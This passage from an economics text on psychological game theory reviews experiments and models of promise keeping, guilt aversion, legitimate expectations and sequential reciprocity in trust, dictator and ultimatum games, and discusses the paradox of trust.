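In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) varied both promises and expectations by running Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome. The chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%, and players learned which after exchanging messages. Someone who has received a promise should expect more when a switch is unlikely, because he will probably face the person who made it. Players' beliefs fit this reasoning, and dictators who had promised put the recipient's expectation at 0.80 when a switch was unlikely and 0.66 when it was likely.

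The next table shows how often these dictators shared, with the number of decisions in brackets.

| Recipient | Switch unlikely (higher expectations) | Switch likely (lower expectations) |
|---|---|---|
| Received the dictator's promise | 51% (214) | 58% (72) |
| New, with a promise from someone else | 47% (47) | 28% (173) |
| New, with no promise | 24% (21) | 27% (48) |

Higher expectations had no significant effect on whether dictators kept their own promises (51% did when expectations were higher and 58% when they were lower). But higher expectations made dictators more likely to honour someone else's promise, raising the sharing rate from 28% to 47%. This pattern is the opposite of what conditional guilt aversion predicts. Having made the promise themselves raised dictators' sharing rate from 28% to 58% when a switch was likely, but had no significant effect when a switch was unlikely.

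Someone with both motives could produce this pattern, erratic as it looks. For example, a dictator with a θ of 0.7 and a c of 2 feels about 4.7 of guilt if she grabs when the recipient's expectation is 0.80, and 3.9 when it is 0.66. These figures allow for the one-in-six chance that sharing would have brought him nothing anyway. Grabbing gains her 4, so if someone else made him the promise, she shares in the first case and grabs in the second. If she made the promise herself, breaking it lowers her payoff by another 2, so she shares in both cases. If he received no promise and his expectation is about 0.4, her guilt is only 2.3 and she grabs.

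For such a person, either guilt or commitment can be enough, so expectations make no difference if she would keep her promise anyway, and having promised makes no difference if guilt would already lead her to do the same thing. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues did not propose this explanation. They conclude only that people value keeping their own promises regardless of beliefs, while expectations may still affect whether they honour other people's.

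Both interpretations rely on some very small groups. The researchers also asked dictators for their beliefs before any switch took place, so they had to assume what dictators with new partners believed afterward. We can't learn much about expectations from the top row either, because the change in beliefs was worth only about €0.75. If dictators responded as weakly as the students in Los Angeles, sharing would have risen by one to two percentage points, which an experiment of this size could not detect.

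### Promises and agreements

In Vanberg's game, unlike the original trust game, players could promise each other to share before either knew who would decide. This difference may matter, because their messages often amounted to an informal agreement. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, returned to the trust game, in which only the trustee could send a message, and added a 50% chance of a partner switch for trusters who had trusted. They ran it with 226 students in Rome.

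The results were the reverse of Vanberg's. Trustees who had promised shared 74% of the time with the truster who had received their promise and 70% of the time with a truster who had received one from someone else, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the new truster had received no promise, only 59% shared, significantly fewer than in either other group. Second-order beliefs followed the same pattern, at 70%, 67% and 54%. Sharing therefore seemed to depend on expectations here rather than on whether the trustee had made the promise personally.

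Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that people may feel bound by an agreement in a way they don't by a one-sided promise. They add that a player in Vanberg's game may ask herself whether her partner would have shared if their roles had been reversed, a question that doesn't arise in the trust game because only the trustee can share. They offered both explanations after seeing the results, and testing them would require an experiment with both kinds of message in the same game. Differences between German and Italian students could also play a part, although in one condition of the 2018 experiment it did matter in Rome whether people had made the promise themselves.

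The 2021 experiment also shows that people who make promises differ from people who don't. When the new truster had received no promise from anyone, trustees who had promised somebody else shared 59% of the time, while those who had made no promise shared 39% of the time. Part of the large gap that Charness and Dufwenberg found between trustees who promised and trustees who didn't may therefore reflect who chose to promise. Ismayilov and Potters similarly argued that trustworthy people are more likely to make promises, and that promises don't make people trustworthy. They also found that trustees shared more often if the truster had received their message, whether or not it contained a promise.

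### What the other person gives up

Sengupta and Vanberg (2023), in *Promise keeping and reliance damage*, propose that people also care how much someone loses by relying on their promise. In the original trust game, the truster would have got 5 by staying out, so he loses that 5 if he relies on the trustee and she grabs. If staying out had paid 7, he would have lost 7. This loss is the same whether he was confident that she would share or barely willing to take the risk, whereas simple guilt depends on what he expected.

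The trusters in their experiment chose without knowing the value of what they were giving up. The results were consistent with the idea that reliance damage affects whether people keep promises, and that people want to avoid causing regret. American contract law contains a similar idea. Ederer and Stremitzer note that the doctrine of promissory estoppel protects someone who loses by relying on another person, but only if that person's promise led him to do so.

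Reliance damage can't explain why Vanberg's dictators favoured the people they had made promises to. His recipients had no decision to make, so they gave up nothing by believing a promise. Reliance damage could, however, have contributed to sharing in the trust games.

Another recent experiment suggests that promisors do care about beliefs. *Incomplete Promises and the Norm of Keeping Promises* (Mittlaender Leme de Souza, 2024) studies promises that leave open what should happen in some circumstances. When such a circumstance arose, promisors distorted their beliefs in ways that let them break the promise without guilt. They would have little reason to do this if their beliefs did not affect how they felt. But the finding also makes stated beliefs less reliable as evidence, because someone who has decided to break a promise may persuade herself that nobody was counting on it.

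The experiments make it likely that both motives are at work, and that expectations usually have a small effect. Expectations probably matter even without a promise, but a promise may well make people more sensitive to them. An experimenter could test this by combining Vanberg's switch of partners with the random devices of Ederer and Stremitzer. The switch would determine by chance whether a dictator faced the person she had made a promise to. The devices would change the recipient's expectations by several dollars, whereas varying the probability of a switch can change them by only about a euro.

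## When other people's expectations lose their force

Simple guilt treats every expectation alike, however high it is. Suppose a driver expects all 20 in Tipper's wallet, and her θ is 2. If she tips 5, she keeps 15 but leaves him 15 short, so her utility is 15 − 2 × 15 = −15. Tipping all 20 gives her 0, the most she can get. Few real passengers would do this, and most would probably think the driver was unreasonable to expect so much.

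### Expecting too much

In *The limits of guilt*, Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017) looked for the point at which higher expectations stop increasing gifts. At the University of Innsbruck, 108 dictators each had €16 and stated how much they would give for every amount the recipient might expect, from nothing to the full €16.

| Recipient expects | Average gift |
|---|---|
| €0 | €2.57 |
| €4 | €3.44 |
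| €8 | €3.75 |
| €12 | €3.34 |
| €16 | €2.88 |

The average gift rose by about 15 cents for each extra euro the recipient expected, until the recipient expected half the money. Beyond that, it fell by about 11 cents per euro. The fall is less certain than the rise, since the correlation above €8 just misses statistical significance (p = 0.06). Over the whole range the correlation was −0.01, so a linear analysis would have missed the pattern. The Stockholm data show a similar pattern. Dictators there gave 28% of the money when the recipient expected between 20% and 40% of it, and 22% when the recipient expected more.

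About a fifth of the Innsbruck dictators showed the rise and fall in their own schedules. Balafoutas and Fornwagner counted a dictator in this group if any turning point had a significant rise before it and a significant fall after it. Searching for any such point makes a chance finding more likely, but turning points found by chance would fall above half the money as often as below it. Of these 22 dictators, eight turned at exactly €8, 13 turned earlier and only one turned later, at €9.

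The dictators could also explain their choices, though fewer than half did. In comments that Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2016) printed in the working-paper version, one wrote "Asking 16 is rudeness", and another said that a recipient who expected €8 or more should get nothing. The researchers suspect that dictators were punishing greed, but admit that they can't be sure. The recipients hadn't asked for anything; they had guessed the average gift, with a prize for the closest guess. A guess of 16 would have been a bad forecast, but at least one dictator seems to have taken it for a demand.

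The same idea might explain why trustees in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment shared less when staying out paid the truster $7 instead of $5. As Balafoutas and Fornwagner read it, a truster who gives up $5 is asking the trustee to sacrifice $4 so that he can gain $5 on average. If he gives up $7, he is asking for the same sacrifice so that he can gain only $3.

Their working paper turns the idea into a formula. Each giver has a number H, the highest expectation she considers legitimate. If the recipient's expectation τ is below H, her utility is

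(M − t) − θ · (H − τ) · max(τ − t, 0)²

If τ is H or more, she feels no guilt. Otherwise, her best gift is τ − 1/(2θ(H − τ)), or nothing if that is negative. Suppose H is 8 and θ is 0.5 (θ is on a different scale here, so it can't be compared with Tipper's).

| Recipient expects | Best gift |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 5.50 |
| 7 | 6.00 |
| 7.5 | 5.50 |
| 8 or more | 0 |

One person's gift drops sharply near H, but the average gift across people with different values of H could fall gradually. The formula doesn't fit another fifth of the dictators, who gave less as expectations rose, although the working paper presents them as a case of it. When the recipient expects nothing, no gift can fall short, so the formula predicts a gift of 0, which can't fall any further as expectations rise. These dictators must have had some other reason to give.

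### Where the turn comes

Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka (2021), in *Descriptive Norms and Guilt Aversion*, separated the recipient's expectation from custom by telling dictators about both. The dictators divided €14 twice in Cologne, with a different recipient each time. Before the second division, 121 of them saw the new recipient's guess and the average first gift of the other dictators in the session. Because they knew what others had given, they could learn little more about the custom from the guess.

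The turning point was the dictator's own first gift. Each extra euro the recipient expected raised her second gift by 29 cents up to that point and lowered it by 17 cents beyond it. A dictator who first gave €4 would, by these estimates, give 57 cents less to someone who expects €2 than to someone who expects €4, and 68 cents less to someone who expects €8. A recipient does best if he expects exactly what she would have given anyway. Danilov and colleagues found no clear turning point at half the money or at the average gift of the others.

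The amounts other dictators gave had a stronger and simpler effect. Each extra euro in their average raised a dictator's gift by 39 cents, and dictators did not dismiss high averages. Danilov and colleagues suggest that it is easier to call one person's hopes unreasonable than to dismiss what several people have done.

In a second experiment, dictators saw their own recipient's guess and that of an unrelated recipient. Both guesses are equally informative about custom, but a dictator can disappoint only her own recipient. Each extra euro her recipient guessed raised her gift by 13 cents, up to the amount of her first gift. Above that amount, his guess had no significant effect. The unrelated recipient's guess had no significant effect at any level. This is decent evidence that guilt matters apart from custom. It also makes the finding that dictators punish high expectations look less dependable,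 since here they seem only to have ignored them.

Danilov and colleagues conclude that people use expectations in a self-serving way, treating low expectations as an excuse to give less. In the first experiment, 36% of dictators cut their gift the second time, and only 13% raised it. They also cite a trust game by Pelligra, Reggiani and Zizzo, in which trustees ignored expectations higher than the amount they had already decided to return.

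The Innsbruck dictators never made a gift without thinking about expectations, so we can't tell whether their turning points also matched the amount they would have given anyway. It is possible, since most of those with a turning point below €8 may have intended to give less than half.

People may also discount an expectation because it rests on ignorance. Khalmetski (2016), in *Testing guilt aversion with an exogenous shift in beliefs*, studied a game in which a sender can profit by lying to a receiver. The sender knows how much he would gain by lying, but the receiver knows only the probability of each possible gain. By changing those probabilities, Khalmetski could raise the receiver's expectations without changing the sender's actual gain. Senders lied less when receivers had reason to expect more, but only when the gain from lying was moderate. Danilov and colleagues take the experiment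 to suggest that people tend to ignore a high expectation based on different information from their own.

### When someone has earned the money

Simple guilt also has the odd effect of favoring whoever expects more when someone must choose between people. Suppose an employer can promote one of two employees, and the promotion is worth 10 to either. The better worker thinks she has a 30% chance and the worse one thinks he has an 80% chance. Passing her over would disappoint her by 3, while passing him over would disappoint him by 8, so an employer who felt only simple guilt would promote the worse worker because he was overconfident.

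Ghidoni and Ploner (2020), in *When do the expectations of others matter?*, predicted that people would meet others' expectations more readily when doing so was also just. In their first study, in Trento, each pair of students earned a wallet of €7 by counting zeros in tables. One student then lost the wallet and the other found it. A finder who kept it ended up with €12 and the owner with nothing. A finder who returned it had €9, and the €7 went either to the owner or, by mistake, to a third student who had done no work. The money had a four-in-six, five-in-six or six-in-six chance of reaching the owner, and only the finder knew which. The finder also saw how often the owner expected finders to return wallets.

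Contrary to the hypothesis, finders paid less attention to the owner's expectation when the wallet was likely to reach him. In a second study, an uninvolved person gave a reward to one of two workers, and expectations again had less influence when one worker had clearly done better. Justice had more influence than guilt overall, but expectations still affected choices when it was less obvious what was fair.

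So an expectation can lose its force without being excessive. An owner who expects to get back money he worked for isn't asking too much, but a finder who already thinks she ought to return the wallet doesn't need guilt to motivate her.

### Whose disappointment counts

People seem to respond more to the expectations of those they are close to. In *The short arm of guilt*, Morell (2019) divided participants into groups and let dictators choose a gift for each expectation the recipient might hold. Higher expectations raised gifts more when the recipient belonged to the dictator's own group. An earlier version of the paper reports this for expectations of up to half the money. The result fits the psychologists' view that guilt arises mainly in relationships, though groups formed in a laboratory are very weak relationships.

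In the 2007 model of guilt, people can be disappointed only about their own payoffs. But a donor to a famine appeal may be disappointed if an official pockets the money, even though this doesn't change the donor's own payoff. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2018) built a game around this case in *Embezzlement and Guilt Aversion*. A donor starts with 150, an intermediary with 80 and a recipient with 10. If the donor gives 25, the intermediary can pass it all on or, in one version, keep 20 and pass on 5. The recipient gets double the amount passed on, either 50 or 10.

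To allow for guilt towards the donor, they changed whose money the expectation is about. The intermediary's guilt is now

θ · max(what the donor expected the recipient to get − what the recipient gets, 0)

If the donor was certain that the intermediary would be honest, embezzling leaves the recipient with 40 less than the donor expected. Embezzling earns the intermediary 20, so guilt alone keeps him honest if his θ is above 0.5. If the donor thought honesty and embezzlement equally likely, the shortfall is only 20 and θ must be above 1.

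The behavior of about a quarter of the intermediaries was consistent with this kind of guilt. The estimated effect was the same for the donor's expectation as for the recipient's, even though only the recipient could lose money from the theft.

The donor had a stake in what happened to his gift. In *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023) included a game in which the first player has no such stake. The first player can give the second player 25 that belongs to a third player. Whatever the second player passes on is doubled and goes to the third player, and the first player ends up with 170 regardless. Second players were about as likely to respond to this first player's expectation as to that of someone with money at stake. Across all the games, Attanasi and colleagues classified 26% of second players as guilt-averse.

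Second players might have treated the first player's expectation as a clue to the third player's, so the researchers ran a further version in which second players also knew the third player's actual expectation. The result held. They conclude that guilt comes from failing to act as another person believed one would, even if the money at stake belongs to someone else. But these experiments also used schedules, which may explain the result by leading participants to vary their answers no matter who holds the expectation.

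### The pleasure of giving more

Some people may enjoy exceeding expectations. Dhami and colleagues describe a passenger who thinks the driver expects 10% of the fare and gets extra pleasure from tipping 15%. The simplest formula for this motive, called surprise-seeking, is the mirror image of guilt. Instead of subtracting θ · max(τ − t, 0), it adds

σ · max(t − τ, 0)

where σ (sigma) is the pleasure from each unit above what the driver expected. As it stands the formula is too crude. If σ is below 1, the pleasure is never worth the money, and if it is above 1, a passenger who has passed the driver's expectation will go on until her wallet is empty. The pleasure has to fade as the surprise grows.

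Suppose that a passenger feels no guilt and gets 2 units of pleasure from each of the first three units she tips above τ, and none from any further units. If the driver expects nothing, she tips 3 and gets 6 in pleasure. If he expects 2, she tips 5 for the same pleasure, which is still worth it. If he expects 4, she would have to spend 7 to get 6, so she leaves nothing, even though she has no wish to punish him for greed.

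Khalmetski and colleagues proposed surprise-seeking to explain why some dictators in Frankfurt gave less as expectations rose. Balafoutas and Fornwagner object that it can't explain people whose gifts rise and then fall, because in Khalmetski's model each person's gifts move in only one direction. They are right about the model, but the example of the passenger whose pleasure fades shows that the desire to surprise can produce a rise followed by a fall.

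A more serious difficulty is that a schedule shows how a person responds to expectations but can't establish why. In the comments from Innsbruck, several dictators who gave less when the recipient expected more complained that the recipient expected too much, which sounds more like annoyance than pleasure in surprising people. The comments also cast some doubt on whether guilt motivated the dictators who gave more when the recipient expected more. One of them wrote of rewarding a recipient who "thinks that I'm generous", which isn't guilt.

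### Keeping an expectation from arising

People who dislike disappointing others may prefer to keep them from expecting anything. Nielsen and Sebald, who extended psychological games to players who may be unaware of some of the available choices, give an example. Bob is planning a birthday party and would love Ann to come, but she has an exam the next morning. She could take it two weeks later, though she would rather get it over with. If Bob knows about the later date, he expects her to come, and she may postpone the exam to avoid letting him down. If he doesn't know, he accepts the exam as a good excuse and doesn't expect her. Ann can then stay at home without guilt, so she has a reason not to mention the later date.

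Suppose that taking the exam early is worth 4 to her, her company is worth 10 to Bob, and her θ is 0.5. If he is sure she will come, she would feel 5 units of guilt for staying away, so she goes to the party. If he has never heard of the later date, she would feel no guilt for staying away. A higher θ would only strengthen her reason for keeping quiet. Simple guilt depends on Bob's disappointment, but many people would feel bad about hiding the later date to prevent it.

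### Who decides what is legitimate

The smallest repair to simple guilt is a ceiling. With H again standing for the highest legitimate expectation, Tipper's guilt becomes

θ · max(min(τ, H) − t, 0)

where min(τ, H) is the smaller of the two. If H is 5 and θ is 2, she tips 3 when the driver expects 3, and 5 when he expects 5, 8 or the whole wallet. Danilov and colleagues suggest something slightly softer, in which the part of an expectation above the ceiling still counts, but for less. Neither version makes gifts fall. For that, θ itself would have to shrink once the driver's expectation passed H, as it might if she resented him for it.

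The harder problem is where H comes from. If Tipper chooses it herself, she can decide that drivers are entitled to nothing, and then she never feels guilty and tips like someone with a θ of 0, however high her own θ is. If H comes from what people in general think is fair, guilt depends on a norm as well as a forecast, so guilt aversion is hard to distinguish from following the norm. To keep the model testable, an experimenter would have to measure H separately, perhaps by asking people with no money at stake what a recipient is entitled to expect.

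Suppose a dictator would give €2 out of €14 if she knew nothing about the recipient, and then learns that he expects €5. If the ceiling is half the money, his expectation should make her give more. If the ceiling is the €2 she would have given anyway, as the Cologne experiments suggest, it won't. Raising expectations would then get people to give what they already had in mind, but not to give more.

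## Reciprocity: answering intentions in kind

Simple guilt depends on how much the other person expected to get, regardless of why he acted as he did. Someone who cares about reciprocity also considers whether he meant to help or harm her, which depends on what he thought would happen next.

In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, Bob can leave Ann with 5 or let her divide 10 between them, either taking 9 and leaving him 1 or taking 1 and leaving him 9. If he lets her divide the money expecting her to take 9, he is being kind, because he means to give her 9 instead of 5. If he expects her to take 1, he is being unkind, because he is costing her 4 so that he can have 9. His move is the same in both cases, so Ann can judge it only by guessing what he thought she would do.

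If Ann cares enough about reciprocity, she will do the opposite of what she thinks he expected. She rewards him by giving him 9 if she thinks he expected her to take 9, and punishes him by leaving him 1 if she thinks he was counting on her generosity. As with the flowers and chocolates, there is no equilibrium in which she has a definite plan.

### An evening at the opera or the boxing

Rabin introduced his 1993 model with a couple who want to spend the evening together, though she prefers the opera and he prefers boxing. X stands for the size of the stakes.

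| | He goes to the opera | He goes to the boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to the opera | She gets 2X, he gets X | Both get 0 |
| She goes to the boxing | Both get 0 | She gets X, he gets 2X |

If they care only about these payoffs, going to the opera together and going to the boxing together are both equilibria. Reciprocity adds an equilibrium in which each goes alone to their favourite event.

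Suppose she thinks he is going to the boxing even though he expects her at the opera. He could have joined her and had X, so he is giving up X in order to cost her 2X. This is as unkind as he can be, and it counts as −1 on Rabin's scale, which runs from −1 to ½. Her utility is

own payoff + his kindness · (1 + her kindness)

If she gives in and joins him, she gets X. Her kindness is 0, because she has only avoided hurting them both, so her utility is X − 1. If she stays at the opera, she gets nothing and deprives him of 2X. Her kindness is then −1, so her utility is 0. She therefore stays if X is below 1. He reasons the same way, and they spend the evening apart out of spite.

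No fixed payoffs could produce both this equilibrium and the one in which they go to the boxing together. He goes to the boxing in both, but she strictly prefers to stay away in the first and to join him in the second, solely because their beliefs differ.

Kindness in this model has an upper and a lower limit, so money matters more than kindness when the stakes are large enough. Rabin thought this realistic. Most people would refuse 10 cents if someone else was keeping the other 90, but few would refuse $1 million because someone else was keeping $9 million.

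Reciprocity can also make people help each other. In Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players each get 4X if both cooperate and X if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 6X and the other gets nothing. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is one too if X is below ¼.

Altruism can't explain this pair of equilibria. An altruist who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2X so that the other player gains 4X. By cooperating with a defector, he would give up only X and the other player would gain 5X, so he should be even more willing to do that. Cooperation also has to be voluntary to earn a reward. In Rabin's model, if the rules force one player to cooperate, the other has no kindness to return and defects.

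### Reciprocity in the trust game

Rabin's model covers games in which both players choose at once. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended the idea to games in which they take turns. A player's utility in a two-player game is

own payoff + θ · own kindness · the other's kindness

The kindness of a choice is what the player thinks it will give the other person minus the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given her. It is negative when he expects to give her less than the midpoint. The product of the two kindness terms is positive when they have the same sign, so people gain by returning kindness for kindness and unkindness for unkindness.

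Players also reassess each other after every move. Without this rule, a player who initially thought well of her partner could keep rewarding him after he betrayed her.

In the trust game, the calculation has three steps:

1. A truster who thinks the trustee will share with probability q expects his trust to give her 10q + 14(1 − q), or 14 − 4q. Staying out would give her 5. The midpoint is (19 − 4q)/2, so the kindness of trusting her is (9 − 4q)/2.
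2. She can give him 10 by sharing or 0 by grabbing. The midpoint is 5, so her kindness is 5 if she shares and −5 if she grabs.
3. Sharing costs her 4 and raises her kindness by 10. She therefore shares if θ · 10 · (9 − 4q)/2 is above 4, which means that θ must be above 4/(5(9 − 4q)).

The table compares these thresholds with the ones for simple guilt. The two kinds of θ are on different scales, so only the direction in each column matters.

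| q | Kindness of trusting her | θ needed to share: reciprocity | θ needed to share: simple guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.09 | (never shares) |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The more confident the truster is that the trustee will share, the more willing a guilt-averse trustee is to share and the less willing a reciprocal one is. The reciprocal trustee is less willing because the truster's choice is less generous. If he thinks she will probably grab, he expects his trust to give her almost 14, but if he is certain she will share, he expects it to give her 10 and earn him a profit.

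Reciprocity can make expectations self-defeating, whereas guilt can make them self-fulfilling. Suppose the trustee has a θ of 0.12. She grabs if she thinks he was certain she would share, and shares if she thinks he was certain she would grab. The only q that can be correct is about 0.58, at which she is indifferent. If θ is above 0.16, expectations are no longer self-defeating, because she shares no matter what he expected.

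Reciprocity can also reverse the effect of forward induction. If the truster cares only about money, the trustee can infer from his trust that he expected at least 5. This makes a guilt-averse trustee more willing to share, but a reciprocal trustee may see his trust as less kind and so be less willing.

Some trustees may be guilt-averse and others reciprocal, and their opposite reactions could cancel out in the averages. This might help to explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found no correlation between trusters' guesses and trustees' choices in Bergen. It can't explain their similar result with dictators in Stockholm, because the recipients there had made no move for anyone to reciprocate. (The difference in direction also lets researchers sort individuals by motive, as Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, have done.)

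A guilt-averse trustee needs to know only what the truster expected and will get, while a reciprocal trustee also needs to know what else the truster could have done. Battigalli and colleagues therefore class reciprocity, unlike simple guilt, among the motives that depend on the rules of the game.

In the 2004 model, raising the stakes makes the trustee more willing to share. If every payoff in the trust game doubles, the gain from grabbing doubles, but the product of the two kindness terms quadruples, so the trustee needs only half as high a θ to share. Rabin's model predicts the opposite. The 2004 prediction would be hard to believe for very large sums, unless θ falls as the stakes rise.

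### An option nobody would use

Measuring kindness from a midpoint causes trouble when one of the available options is terrible. In a mini-ultimatum game, for example, a proposer can either split 10 evenly with a responder or make a greedy offer of 9 for him and 1 for her. She can accept the greedy offer or reject it, and if she rejects it, neither gets anything.

If he makes the greedy offer and expects her to accept it, he is giving her 1 when he could have given her 5. The midpoint is 3, so his kindness is −2. If she rejects the offer, she loses 1 and he loses 9, so she rejects it when θ · 2 · 9 > 1, that is, when θ is above about 0.06.

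Now suppose the proposer also has a bomb that would cost each of them 100. He has no reason to use it, but it lowers the least he could give her to −100 and the midpoint to −47.5. The greedy offer, which gives her 1, then has a kindness of 48.5, so the theory implies that she should be deeply grateful for it.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg, who give this example, find the conclusion absurd. The models of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger both avoid it by excluding wasteful options, roughly those that hurt both players, from the calculation of the least a player could have given. Without the bomb, the midpoint returns to 3 and greed is unkind again. The two models define waste differently, and the difference matters a great deal for trust.

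### When both sides expect the worst

The mini-ultimatum game can also end in what Battigalli and Dufwenberg call a "street fight", in which the proposer makes the greedy offer even though he knows the responder will reject it.

Suppose she expects the greedy offer and plans to reject it. Her plan leaves him with nothing when she could have let him have 9. Rejection hurts them both, so it doesn't count towards the midpoint, and her kindness is 0 − 9 = −9. An even split would give each of them 5. If he makes the greedy offer instead, they each lose that 5, but her loss is worth θ · 9 · 5 to him. If his θ is above 1/9, he therefore prefers to make the greedy offer, knowing she will reject it, to punish her for planning to do so.

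The same two people could also have a peaceful equilibrium. If she expects an even split, her plan to reject a greedy offer does him no harm, so he has nothing to avenge. He then only has to compare the 5 he would get from an even split with the 0 he would get from a greedy offer.

Rabin proved that in his model every game has at least one "unkind equilibrium", so no set of rules can guarantee that people part on good terms. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model can rule out unkind equilibria in some games. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the money grow. If both care enough about reciprocity, the model's only equilibrium is one in which they are kind to each other.

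Equilibria of mutual spite are believable, given that feuds and long strikes happen. But they make the theory hard to use, because an economist who knows the payoffs and everyone's θ may still be unable to tell whether two people will cooperate or fight.

### The paradox of trust

Rabin's model rules out repaying trust when the truster is certain of being repaid, even though this seems an obvious case of reciprocity. Suppose he is certain that the trustee will share. He then sees a choice between trusting her, which gives each of them 10, and staying out, which gives each of them 5. Staying out would hurt both, so the model excludes it as wasteful, like the bomb. That leaves no other option to compare with trusting her, so its kindness is 0. With no kindness to repay, she grabs, which contradicts his certainty that she would share.

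Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, illustrate what they call the paradox of trust with a worker whose employer pays her more than he has to. She reasons that he raised her wage because he predicted that she would be grateful and work harder. Since he was looking after his own profits, she sees no reason not to look after herself. Rabin (1993) noticed a similar case and suggested that people may have a separate wish to reward trust.

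Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's 2004 model avoids the paradox because its definition of waste doesn't depend on what the truster believes. An option is wasteful only if some other option is at least as good for both players whatever happens later, and sometimes better. Staying out is not wasteful, because it protects the truster if the trustee grabs. It therefore counts towards the midpoint, and trusting her is kind even when q is 1. The thresholds in the table rely on this definition.

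Isoni and Sugden object that the 2004 definition gives strange results in other games. In one of their games, each player gets 0 if the truster stays out and 1 if he trusts and the trustee shares. If she doesn't share, he gets 0.5 and she loses 0.5. She has no reason not to share, and he gains by trusting her whatever she does, so trusting her seems sensible rather than kind. Yet the definition gives it a kindness of 0.5, because staying out would protect her from her own foolish choice. Now suppose that she gets 0.5 if she doesn't share. She still has no reason not to share, but staying out now counts as wasteful, and the kindness of trusting her falls to 0.

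Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) accept in their reply, *Modelling Kindness*, that this is a flaw, and they change the definition. An option is now wasteful if the player choosing has another that is at least as good for them whatever the other player does, and sometimes better. This makes the kindness of trust 0 in both of Isoni and Sugden's games and changes nothing in the ordinary trust game. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger know of no other game in which the revision matters.

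They defend the rest of their approach on several grounds. It allows workers to repay high wages with effort, as they do in experiments. It also avoids a sudden jump in Rabin's model, where the truster's kindness falls from ½, the top of the scale, to 0 as q passes one half, although what he does for the trustee hardly changes. And if he did stay out, that would suggest he wasn't certain she would share, so it seems wrong to judge staying out as though he had been certain.

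Their most persuasive argument is that friends who treat us well probably enjoy our friendship and expect to keep benefiting from it, but this doesn't make them unkind.

Isoni and Sugden think the problem is more fundamental. These models define kindness as a free gift, but a truster is inviting the trustee to do something together that will benefit both. They call the trustee's motive for accepting the invitation "reciprocal cooperation", which means doing one's part in a mutually beneficial practice as long as others do theirs. Expecting to gain from a gift may make it less of a gift, but it is compatible with cooperation, which is meant to benefit everyone who takes part.

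The two views predict different responses to a truster's confidence. Trustees who are repaying kindness should be less willing to share with a truster who was confident they would, whereas his confidence should not deter trustees who are cooperating. An experiment that found more sharing with confident trusters would be evidence against the kindness view, but it could not establish that trustees are cooperating, because guilt aversion also predicts more sharing.

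### Do intentions matter beyond outcomes?

A person who cares only about who ends up with what should make the same choice from a given set of options, however those options came about. Experimenters can test this by offering people the same options after different histories.

Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith (2003) compared trust games with dictator games. The second mover in the trust game and the dictator had the same choices, but nobody had trusted the dictator. Isoni and Sugden report that second movers were more likely than dictators to give up money for the other player. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2008) compared how people responded to moves chosen by a person and moves made by a random device. People rewarded and punished more strongly when a person had chosen the move.

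Neither altruism nor a dislike of inequality can explain these differences on its own. The comparison between trust and dictator games is weaker evidence that people respond to kindness in particular. A truster has shown that he expects something in return, so a guilt-averse person might also share more with him than with a passive recipient. Someone who has learned to reward trust might do the same. Letting a random device choose the other player's move removes that player's intentions more directly.

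Earlier evidence on whether intentions matter was mixed. In their 2004 paper, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger cite one study in which only the final distribution of money mattered, and several in which intentions mattered too, especially when people responded to unkindness.

In *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007) tested the 2004 model by measuring beliefs as well as choices. In Antwerp, 66 pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw what the first had done.

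| First mover | If the second mover cooperates | If the second mover defects | Second movers who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | €6 each | First gets €0, second gets €8 | 10 of 27 |
| Defects | First gets €8, second gets €0 | €2 each | 0 of 39 |

Whatever the first mover did, cooperating cost the second mover €2 and gave the first mover an extra €6. An altruist who thought this worthwhile after the first mover cooperated should also have thought so after the first mover defected, yet none of the 39 did. This is good evidence against unconditional altruism, but it doesn't show that intentions matter. A dislike of inequality predicts the same pattern, because cooperating makes the payoffs equal in the first row and very unequal in the second.

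Before they played, first movers guessed how often second movers would cooperate and what second movers expected of them. Second movers guessed how often first movers would cooperate and what first movers had guessed. Each guess within five percentage points of the truth earned €3. Dhaene and Bouckaert counted a choice as consistent with the model if, given the player's beliefs, it earned more money or was the right response to the other player's kindness.

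By this standard, 52 of the 66 first movers behaved consistently. Of the other 14, 12 cooperated even though they thought that defecting would pay more and that the second mover would be unkind. All the second movers behaved consistently, but the test was easy for them to pass. If the first mover cooperated, either choice was consistent, because defecting earned more and cooperating repaid kindness. If the first mover defected, both motives favoured defecting, but a purely selfish person would also have defected.

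In Leuven, another 88 first movers chose between splitting €10 evenly and keeping €7 for themselves. All 40 second movers who received an even offer accepted it, and only 4 of the 44 who received the unequal offer rejected it. First movers had expected 34% to reject it. Of the 88 first movers, 69 behaved consistently with the model. The other 19 offered an even split although, given their beliefs, keeping €7 would both earn them more and return the unkindness they expected from second movers. Dhaene and Bouckaert suggest that these first movers may also have cared about a fair outcome.

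In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) had already proposed a model that combines the two concerns, drawing on a questionnaire about how people judge kindness. A player in their model is kind if he deliberately leaves the other person better off than himself when he could have given her less. An unequal result can also seem kind or unkind when nobody intended it. The model fits the evidence better than a theory based on intentions alone, but it doesn't resolve the paradox of trust. Sharing leaves both players with 10, so a truster who expects the other player to share is neither kind nor unkind.

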